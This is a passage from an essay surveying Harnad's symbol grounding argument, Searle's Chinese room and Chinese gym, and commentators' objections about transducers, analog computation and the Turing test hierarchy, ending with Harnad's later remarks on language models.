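2. The second contains a computer that simulates the net, state for state.
3. The third contains Searle, who carries out the same simulation by hand.

Searle does not understand Chinese, so the computer does not understand it merely by running the simulation. The physical net performs the same computation, so if it does understand Chinese, the reason must be something else, such as its units working in parallel. Harnad knew of no independent reason to think that parallel operation was essential to a mind, and without one, he thought, appealing to it was as arbitrary as appealing to silicon.

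Searle says the example illustrates his own view "nicely", and it does show that a net could not owe its understanding to computation alone. Harnad goes further and says that the physical net does not understand unless someone can show why parallel operation matters. But given his own view of other minds, he can conclude only that the net's computation gives us no reason to think it understands.

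### The Chinese gym

Searle already had his own argument against nets. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that parallel, brain-like machines might escape the Chinese room argument. Searle replied by imagining a gym full of men who speak only English. Each man does the work of a unit or connection in a net, and together they answer questions in Chinese. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. The Churchlands thought a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the men had. Searle agreed that this was possible but said it had nothing to do with computation, since one man could do the same computations in sequence. By 1993 he was saying nothing in the gym could constitute or cause a mental state.

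Harnad thinks Searle's Chinese gym argument proves nothing. He says it relies on the fact that it seems absurd for a gym to understand Chinese, and nobody in the story is the whole gym, so nobody can report that it fails to understand. If the original Chinese room argument had been like this, he says, the Systems Reply would have defeated it. Searle protests that he never meant the gym to answer the Systems Reply, so Harnad has missed the point.

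Its real purpose is clearer from the "trilemma" that Searle puts to connectionists who believe in Strong AI. He asks what makes two nets the same net. If the answer is the computation they perform, the Chinese room argument applies to them. If it is their formal organisation, regardless of what they are made of, he points to the gym, which has the same organisation as neurons but not their causal powers. If it is physical features such as voltage levels, the connectionist has given up computation for neurobiology, and only experiments can decide whether those features are the right ones. Searle adds that nobody had designed the existing nets to duplicate the relevant features of neurons. The web edition presents the argument as a dilemma, without the option of formal organisation.

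The gym therefore fills a gap in Harnad's three-room argument. Someone who thinks parallel operation is essential can object that Searle, working alone, does one thing at a time, but the men in the gym all work at once. However, the man in the Chinese room could say that he did not understand, and no one can say this for the gym as a whole. Searle has to rely on his judgement that it is "out of the question" for the gym to have the causal powers of a brain. He is probably right, but he admits that nobody has identified those powers. Harnad's objection to the gym therefore still holds, even though he mistook its purpose.

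The version with the eight theses includes a more elaborate gym, which simulates the effect of cocaine. Cocaine works partly by preventing the brain from reabsorbing norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In Searle's gym, messenger boys play the norepinephrine molecules, desks play the receptors, and "wicked witches" play the cocaine, pushing the boys away so that they wander about the floor. Searle asks whether anyone will claim that the whole gym now feels a cocaine high, or that he needs a bigger gym.

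Harnad calls the cocaine example a "red herring", because connectionists propose nets as models of physiology, not pharmacology. He dismisses the gym itself as "just a caricature rather than an argument". The first reply is weak, since drugs act by altering normal physiology, and Searle could have avoided it by using thirst, which involves a molecule the body makes itself. The second reply is stronger, because a connectionist who believes that only the pattern matters can say that a few boys and witches reproduce very little of the pattern of a brain on cocaine. On this view, a gym that reproduced the whole pattern would feel high, which Searle makes hard to believe but does not refute.

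None of this counts against the nets in Harnad's model if they are physical and work on analog signals. Searle's trilemma makes their prospects a question for experiment, as Harnad did.

### Harnad's later view

In his 2001 chapter, Harnad blames Searle for some of the confusion about what the Chinese room refutes. Searle had described Strong AI as the view that the mind is a program, that the brain is irrelevant and that the Turing test is decisive. Harnad says that nobody was quite willing to defend this position. He replaces the first two claims with computationalism and implementation independence, and the third with the claim that no empirical test for a mind is stronger than the Turing test. The Chinese room shows that these claims cannot all be true, though any one of them might be. Harnad continued to defend the last, with T3 as the test.

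Harnad thinks Searle claimed too much in two respects. First, Searle thought he had discredited the Turing test, but his argument works only against T2, and only when the candidate is purely computational. Second, Searle thought the argument showed that research should turn from computation to the brain, but hybrid and non-computational machines remained possible.

Harnad is right about the scope of the Chinese room argument. But one system that passes T2 without understanding is enough to show that understanding does not consist in the ability to converse, which was Searle's complaint about the test. Searle had a separate reason to study the brain, namely that brains are the only things known to cause minds.

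In 1993 a machine that could pass T2 was hypothetical. Language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, have since come close enough for Harnad to apply the argument to them. *Language writ large*, his dialogue with GPT-4, began as a blog post in January 2024 and appeared in a journal in February 2025. In it he argues that such models do not understand what they write. He compares a model that has only text to someone trying to learn a first language from the Chinese-Chinese dictionary. But he admits that the models' abilities surprised him, and says it is "not true that we understand how" they do what they do. He suspects that much of the explanation lies in the structure of language itself, which a system with so much text can draw on.

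In an undated blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad says about 1,000 words learned through the senses would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot, with abilities at or near the level of T3, "would have a shot at" meaning what it said.

Harnad (2026), in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a post of 9 June, says he is as confident that language models do not feel as he is that people do. He attributes this confidence to empathy rather than argument, which is surprising from someone who would not let Searle rely on what seemed obvious about a gym. His better reason is that the models "cheat" by drawing on the words of countless people, which would make their fluency weak evidence of a mind. He also suggests that people are easily fooled because humans had never until now met anything else that could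 converse, and so evolved no protection against it.

In the same post he gives T4 more weight than he did in 1993. He says that if it turned out that nothing could pass T3 for a lifetime without sharing some or all of the brain's inner workings, we would be closer to judging a robot as we judge one another. That brings him nearer to Searle, though he would still rely on T3 to find out which of those workings a robot needs.

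## What the other twelve commentators argued

Searle and Harnad disagreed about robots, but both thought the Chinese room argument refuted computationalism. Four of the other commentators rejected the argument outright and so saw no need for Harnad's remedy. Several more agreed that symbols need grounding but doubted that transducers or analog processes could explain it, and two philosophers questioned T3.

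### The processor and the program

In the Chinese room, Searle acts as a computer's processor, the chip that carries out a program. The AI researcher Hayes (1993), in *Computers Don't Follow Instructions*, finds it unsurprising that a chip doesn't understand Chinese. He complains that Searle has reduced the rest of a complex system to "a few rules", so that readers overlook the software. Dyer (1993), in *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, makes the same point about interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. If a system that understood English ran on an interpreter for the language Lisp, nobody would expect the interpreter to understand English too.

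This is the Systems Reply again, and Searle had devised the memorised version of his story to answer it. But Hayes makes a further objection that applies to both versions. He says a person following rules is not a computer running a program. Machine code acts on a chip much as the holes in a punched card act on the levers of a mechanical loom, without anyone reading the card and deciding to comply. Searle does read his rules and comply, so on Hayes's view he is only simulating a computer, and his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence about whether a real one could.

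Harnad replies that Searle steps through exactly the same code as a computer would and gets the same results. It would be odd, he says, if a program produced a mind only when no mind was already running it. He promises to reconsider the Chinese room if Hayes can give a non-arbitrary rule for what counts as running a program, but warns that much of computationalism might need reconsidering too. Hayes does suggest such a rule by distinguishing symbols that physically drive a machine from symbols that a person consciously obeys, but he doesn't explain why that difference should decide whether anything understands Chinese.

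Dyer hypothesises that a mind depends on how matter is organised, whatever the matter is. He grants that simulated water will never make a computer wet, but asks whether real water can do anything *organisational* that a detailed enough simulation cannot. Harnad asks why anyone should think that thought is organisational. Simulated planets don't move, and simulated furnaces don't get hot. He says thought differs from these only because outsiders cannot observe it, so they don't notice when they attribute it to the wrong thing. Like Searle's stomach example, this persuades only people who already doubt that thinking is like arithmetic, so Harnad too has to rely on the Chinese room argument.

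### Having a sensor and being one

Hayes also argues that an ordinary computer can have grounded symbols. He describes a digital camera that turns light into electric charge, lets the charge leak away at a fixed rate, and counts clock ticks until the charge is gone. The count is a number representing the brightness of the light. Physics makes the number depend on the light, and the engineers have built the rest of the computer to store numbers in the same form. They could install a camera that worked on different principles without changing the program, but Hayes does not think this weakens the connection between the program's symbol for brightness and the light.

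Harnad agrees that the camera is grounded "in a trivial sense", but he won't credit it with beliefs. He argues that brightness readings are too simple to support an interpretation as rich as the one we give to human thoughts, and he thinks only the capacities needed to pass T3 could support one. Much of his position depends on the point that a computer can be connected to a robot's sensors but no reprogramming can turn it into those sensors. He hypothesizes that people largely are sensorimotor transducers and their analog extensions, and that the activity of these parts is a component of thinking, so there is no thinking state without transducer activity.

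This explains why Searle's complaint that sensors only supply more symbols did not persuade Harnad. The complaint depends on the assumption that any understanding would have to occur in the part of the robot that receives the symbols. If Harnad is right, the sensors are part of what thinks, but this is a hypothesis based mainly on the make-up of the brain.

McDermott (1993), in *The Digital Computer as Red Herring*, thinks Harnad defines computation too narrowly. He counts transducers and neural nets as computational systems too. He imagines that the brain measures the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other by letting an electrical potential grow after the first arrival and reading its level at the second. This is not symbol manipulation, and he thinks it is analog only in a trivial sense. A model could use a digital clock and counter instead, and McDermott expects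 most people to agree that nothing important would be missing. He understands computationalism as the same claim about a whole mind.

Harnad asks how McDermott would reprogram his Sun workstation to make it an optical transducer. Attaching a transducer would not count, because he could also turn the workstation into a furnace or an aeroplane by attaching the right parts. A simulated rainstorm may contain everything needed to predict rain, but it won't water a dry field. This is a good answer if "computation" means running a program, but it doesn't show that thinking is more like watering a field than like timing a sound.

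McDermott and Harnad are closer on meaning than Harnad allows. McDermott wants to explain how people and computers refer to storms by finding "the right kind of causal link" between storms and internal symbols. He says the link must not depend on an observer, because otherwise nobody could explain how the universe came to contain observers. Harnad replies that the meanings of *his* thoughts, at least, are not relative to an observer, but this doesn't count against McDermott, who also wants an account that doesn't depend on one. They disagree about whether causal connections are enough for meaning. McDermott is "tempted to say Yes" and admits that he doesn't know how to persuade those who say no.

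Dietrich (1993), in *The Ubiquity of Computation*, goes furthest, arguing that every process is a computation. He reasons that measuring a process beyond a certain precision disturbs it, so we can describe at most as many of its states as there are whole numbers. He infers that some program must completely describe its behaviour. He denies that this makes computationalism empty, since "everything is made of atoms" is also a claim about everything and could have turned out false. He says computationalism would be false if human thinking involved solving the halting problem, that is, determining for any program whether it will ever stop.

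That example exposes a gap in his argument, because having a countable number of states doesn't guarantee that a program can describe how a process moves between them. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, yet no program solves the halting problem for all of them. Harnad accepts that a computer could simulate every process, but he argues that being describable by a program is not the same as being a computation, since a real furnace gets hot and a simulated one does not. And if brains, planets and cars all compute, then computation does not explain what is special about brains.

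Dietrich also accuses Harnad of begging the question by defining computation as handling symbols by their shape. He says it is almost a commonplace that computation is "fully semantical", or involves meaning throughout. Harnad asks whether a simulated furnace contains its own interpretation in some way that sentences in a book do not. In his short commentary, Dietrich refers to other works on this point but doesn't answer the question.

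### Unplugging the robot

Dyer has two further objections to making transducers essential. He calls the first "Out of Sight, Out of Mind". If engineers built a system that could read and understand his exchange with Harnad, and then disconnected its eyes and other sensors, on Harnad's view it would lose its mind. The second is that they could connect the system to a virtual reality, where it would need only simulated transducers to perceive a world generated entirely by a computer.

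Harnad accepts the first consequence only if a robot could pass T3 with nothing but a symbol manipulator and some trivial sensors. In that case, he agrees, removing the sensors would turn "the mental lights" off. He finds this no stranger than Dyer's belief that reprogramming a computer to simulate a pen-pal instead of a planetary system would turn them on. But he doubts that such a robot could pass. He also says it is nothing like a brain, which performs transduction and analog processing "all the way through", so losing one's eyes leaves most of the relevant machinery in place.

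This is a reasonable answer about people, but it relies less on the sensors than on the analog processes behind them. Someone in a dark, silent room can still think perfectly well. If transducer activity is part of that person's thinking, most of it must be in what Harnad calls the analog extensions.

Harnad answers the second objection by allowing that a real robot would keep its mind in a virtual world, as a person wearing a headset would. He denies that a virtual robot in a virtual world would have a mind. No real energy strikes a real surface there, so he says only the Cheshire cat's smile and some meaningless symbols remain.

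In *A Grounding of Definition*, Powers (1993) proposes an intermediate case in which a system learns in an accurate virtual world, passes a virtual T3 there, and then passes the real T3 after being plugged into the real world. Harnad agrees that the simulation might in principle supply the blueprint for a real robot, but says that "virtual grounding is not grounding" and invites Powers to try replugging virtual planets. The comparison is unfair to Powers, because a program that controls a simulated arm can be connected to a real one, but a simulated planet can't be connected to anything that would make it orbit the sun. Harnad can still say that grounding begins only when the system is connected to the real world, since that connection would have to include real sensors and motors.

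### Boyle's camera

Boyle accepted most of Harnad's model but made the most damaging criticism of it. He imagines a computer that uses pictures as symbols. A camera records an object, and the computer stores the image as a bitmap, a grid of dots, which serves as its symbol for the object. Unlike the word "horse", a bitmap of a horse is not arbitrary, because it preserves something of the horse's shape. The system also has a transducer, so by Harnad's reasoning the Chinese room argument does not apply to it. Boyle sees no reason in principle why it could not pass T3, but he thinks it has no better claim to a mind than the Chinese room.

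Boyle's reason is how symbols act inside a digital computer. Each rule pairs a pattern with an action, and the computer performs the action when a symbol fits the pattern. The symbol could look like anything, provided that it fits and the action is appropriate. Engineers could replace the picture of a horse with a row of dots, alter the patterns to fit, and the computer would carry on as before. It also does not matter whether the symbol came from a camera or a keyboard. He says that the grounding does not go "all the way through", since it stops where the symbols enter the computer.

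The same applies to Harnad's zebra example. The robot's detectors respond to the animal with the names "horse" and "stripes", and a rule that matches this pair of names produces "zebra". If that rule works by pattern matching, the shape of a horse doesn't affect it. Harnad had said that grounded symbols are constrained by both syntax and the features that connect them to objects. Boyle asks how those features can be a constraint if they don't affect what the symbols do.

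A well-trained robot produces "horse" when horses are present, but once it has produced the name, the name works just like one that someone has typed. Boyle thus gives Searle a better argument than the one about the man in the robot's skull, because it rests directly on how the machine works.

Boyle's argument still needs the premise that a symbol's meaning must influence how the symbol acts inside the system. Harnad could deny this and say that meaning belongs to the whole robot, including the link between name and horse. Boyle's standard might also exclude people, since nerve cells also respond to impulses regardless of what originally caused them.

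Boyle's remedy is "structure-preserving superposition". Harnad had proposed that a system tells objects apart by laying one sensory copy over another. The result depends on the actual shapes, so a horse laid over a donkey leaves a different mismatch from a horse laid over a cow. Boyle recommends that Harnad use such structures as symbols, in place of arbitrary names, so that what a symbol represents would influence everything it caused. He doesn't explain how overlaid shapes could express "and" or "all", which Harnad wanted arbitrary names to do.

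Harnad calls Boyle's commentary friendly and answers it only briefly. He says that experiments must determine how much of a successful robot works by pattern matching, and that grounding, like passing T3, does not come in degrees. He dismisses Boyle's alternative as what Searle would call "speculative neurophysiology", a charge Searle had made against Harnad. None of this answers Boyle's question, which is whether anyone should believe that a T3 robot's symbols mean something to it if experiments showed that the robot works by pattern matching behind its sensors.

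### Does it matter whether the process is analog?

If Boyle is right, Harnad needs the analog part of his model to do more than feed names to a symbol system. MacLennan (1993), in *Grounding Analog Computers*, doubts that being analog helps. An analog computer may represent an object's speed by a smoothly varying voltage, but the voltage stands for speed only because someone interprets it that way. An analog computer's states therefore need grounding as much as a digital computer's do. Sensors also need not be continuous, since a light-sensitive switch has only two positions.

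MacLennan agrees with Harnad that symbols must get their meaning through a system's interactions with the world. He distinguishes pure transduction, which changes the material that carries information but keeps its form, from pure computation, which does the reverse. A device that turns an image into the name of a category does both, so the neural net in Harnad's model is already computing when it sorts horses from donkeys.

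MacLennan also presents a continuous version of the Chinese room. He argues that only the equations matter in an analog computation, not the physical quantities that obey them, so different materials can carry out the same computation. In *Words Lie in our Way* (1994), he concludes that arguments like Searle's work equally well, or equally badly, against analog and digital computers.

Harnad thinks an analog computer would be immune to Searle's argument, but concedes that in ordinary use its states depend just as much on outside interpretation. He adds that continuous quantities are easier to connect to the world, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is connected to the temperature. This creates a problem for his account of the blind Searle, who lacks the robot's analog stages. If those stages matter only because of the equations they obey, Searle could in principle carry them out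 too, perhaps by moving levers smoothly by hand, and he would still see nothing. To rule this out, Harnad has to say that the physical process itself matters, not only its continuity.

In a 2001 post about MacLennan's commentary, a student, Joe Hudson, asked why transduction should be central as long as it supplied enough information for the computation. Harnad replied that dealings with the objects that symbols refer to are the only ones that *cannot* be symbolic, and that they are probably "literally, physically part" of mental states. He added that transduction was unlikely to be the only such process, "as neuropharmacology is showing us", although in 1993 he had dismissed Searle's cocaine example because it concerned pharmacology.

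Honavar, in *A Note on the Symbol Grounding Problem and its Solution*, also thinks the contrast between continuous and discrete is the wrong one, and that the transfer of energy between a system and its surroundings grounds symbols. Harnad largely agrees, and allows that symbols might be a distraction if little of the mind is computational.

Kentridge, in *Cognition, Chaos and Non-Deterministic Symbolic Computation*, argues that any net capable of thought must be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state can lead to large differences later. Symbolic descriptions of such a net can only give probabilities, and examining the finer detail inside each symbol improves the predictions. The symbols in Searle's room have no such detail. Harnad asks whether simulated chaos would do the same job, in which case Kentridge has described another program.

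In *Computational Grounding*, Roitblat argues that much of this dispute comes from an unusually narrow definition of computation. He says a dog catching a frisbee computes the disc's path, even though it does not recite formulas for lift and gravity. He also points to watches that are digital inside but display moving hands on a screen, and doubts that an argument could apply to one kind of system and not the other. Harnad answers that obeying differential equations is physics, and that a computer simulation of a waterfall will never be wet, however close the approximation. If the dog catches the frisbee without using symbols, it is a better example for Harnad than for a defender of computationalism, whatever one calls the process.

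Roitblat's more interesting claim is that even ordinary programs depend on meaning. The number 613 in an aircraft's computer might be the plane's speed, fuel weight or mission number, and a program that confused them could crash the plane. He concludes that a working program cannot be purely syntactic. But the computer distinguishes the three only by where each number is stored, and the programmer chose those locations because of what the numbers mean. The example therefore shows that a useful program needs someone who understands it. Harnad and Searle already allowed that programs have meaning derived from people in this way.

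### Doubts about T3

Bringsjord (1993), in *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems*, accepts the Chinese room argument and says that he has proved computationalism false by a similar one. He argues that passing the Turing test, in any form, cannot guarantee a mind, because a simple program that strings sentences together might, by extraordinary luck, fool a clever judge for as long as the test lasted. Harnad replies that a chimpanzee might type Shakespeare by chance, but we would learn nothing from this about how Shakespeare did it. Harnad never claimed that passing guarantees a mind, and he requires a lifetime's performance, so luck is only a weak objection to his position.

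Bringsjord anticipates this and turns to Harnad's more cautious claim, that we would have no better reason to deny a mind to a robot that passed T3 than to another person. Bringsjord says he has better reasons to think his wife, Elizabeth, has a mind. She has a human face, sense organs like his and a brain much like his, and T3 does not test for any of these. Harnad answers that nobody knows enough about a neighbour's brain to base much on it. But Bringsjord doesn't need to be an expert, because he knows that he has a mind and that his wife is the same kind of creature, with the same kind of origin. He could not say this of the robot, so he does have additional evidence in her case. He also claims that the whole grounding proposal therefore fails, but this does not follow, because a robot's words might be connected to the world even if we had less reason to think it conscious.

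He expects Harnad to fall back on T4 and argues that this would not help. If the robot's brain must closely match a human one, T4 contradicts the common assumption in AI that minds can exist in other materials. If the two need only run the same program, no general method can show that they do, since a finite list of inputs and outputs fits more than one function. Harnad did not need to fall back on T4, since he treats it mainly as a source of hints for passing T3.

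Bringsjord, who holds that people are symbol systems more powerful than any Turing machine, also thinks a mind could survive without any senses or limbs. He finds it easy to imagine thinking without any transduction, and concludes that this is physically possible and that robots need no senses to think. Harnad objects that imagining something does not make it physically possible. Harnad is right, particularly in this case, because someone who imagines losing every sense still imagines having a brain full of the machinery that Harnad considers essential.

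Fetzer (1993), in *The TTT is not the Final Word*, wants to replace Harnad's problem with the "problem of primitives", the question of how the basic signs in a system get their meaning when no other signs define them. He locates meaning inside the system. In his account, a sign's meaning is all the ways the system would tend to behave on becoming aware of it, given the system's motives, beliefs, ethics and abilities. Two signs mean the same if they would produce the same tendencies in every such context. He says this has the advantage of explaining how people act on false beliefs, since their behaviour depends on what they take the world to be like.

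Harnad points out that this account is weak because it leaves the word "aware" unexplained. An engineer building a system that was aware of signs would first have to find out what awareness consists of, which is most of what a theory of meaning was supposed to explain. He also corrects Fetzer's description of grounding as a structural match between symbols and the world. An ungrounded program can have such a match, whereas T3 requires the robot to actually handle the objects.

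Fetzer is more persuasive about evidence. Two systems that behave alike may differ in their origins or inner workings, and he thinks we should take all of this into account and attribute minds by inference to the best explanation. If a robot passed T3 and its builders then revealed that a person had been operating it by remote control, everyone would change their minds about the robot, even though its behaviour had been perfect. Harnad says his method is "reverse engineering", not behaviourism, and that a full description of what made the robot succeed would be the theory Fetzer asks for. But if the builders will have that description anyway, they have no reason to ignore it when they judge whether the robot has a mind.

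MacLennan thinks Harnad makes other minds more mysterious than they are, since scientists who study animal behaviour routinely use external tests to decide whether an animal understands a signal or merely reacts to its physical form. He and his colleagues had also seen meaningful signals evolve in a population of simple machines. They defined communication as behaviour that tends to influence others in a way that benefits the signaller or its group. Harnad replies that whether something has a mind does not depend on what scientists agree to attribute to it or how they define their terms. Searle had made the same distinction between evidence and fact when he objected to T3.
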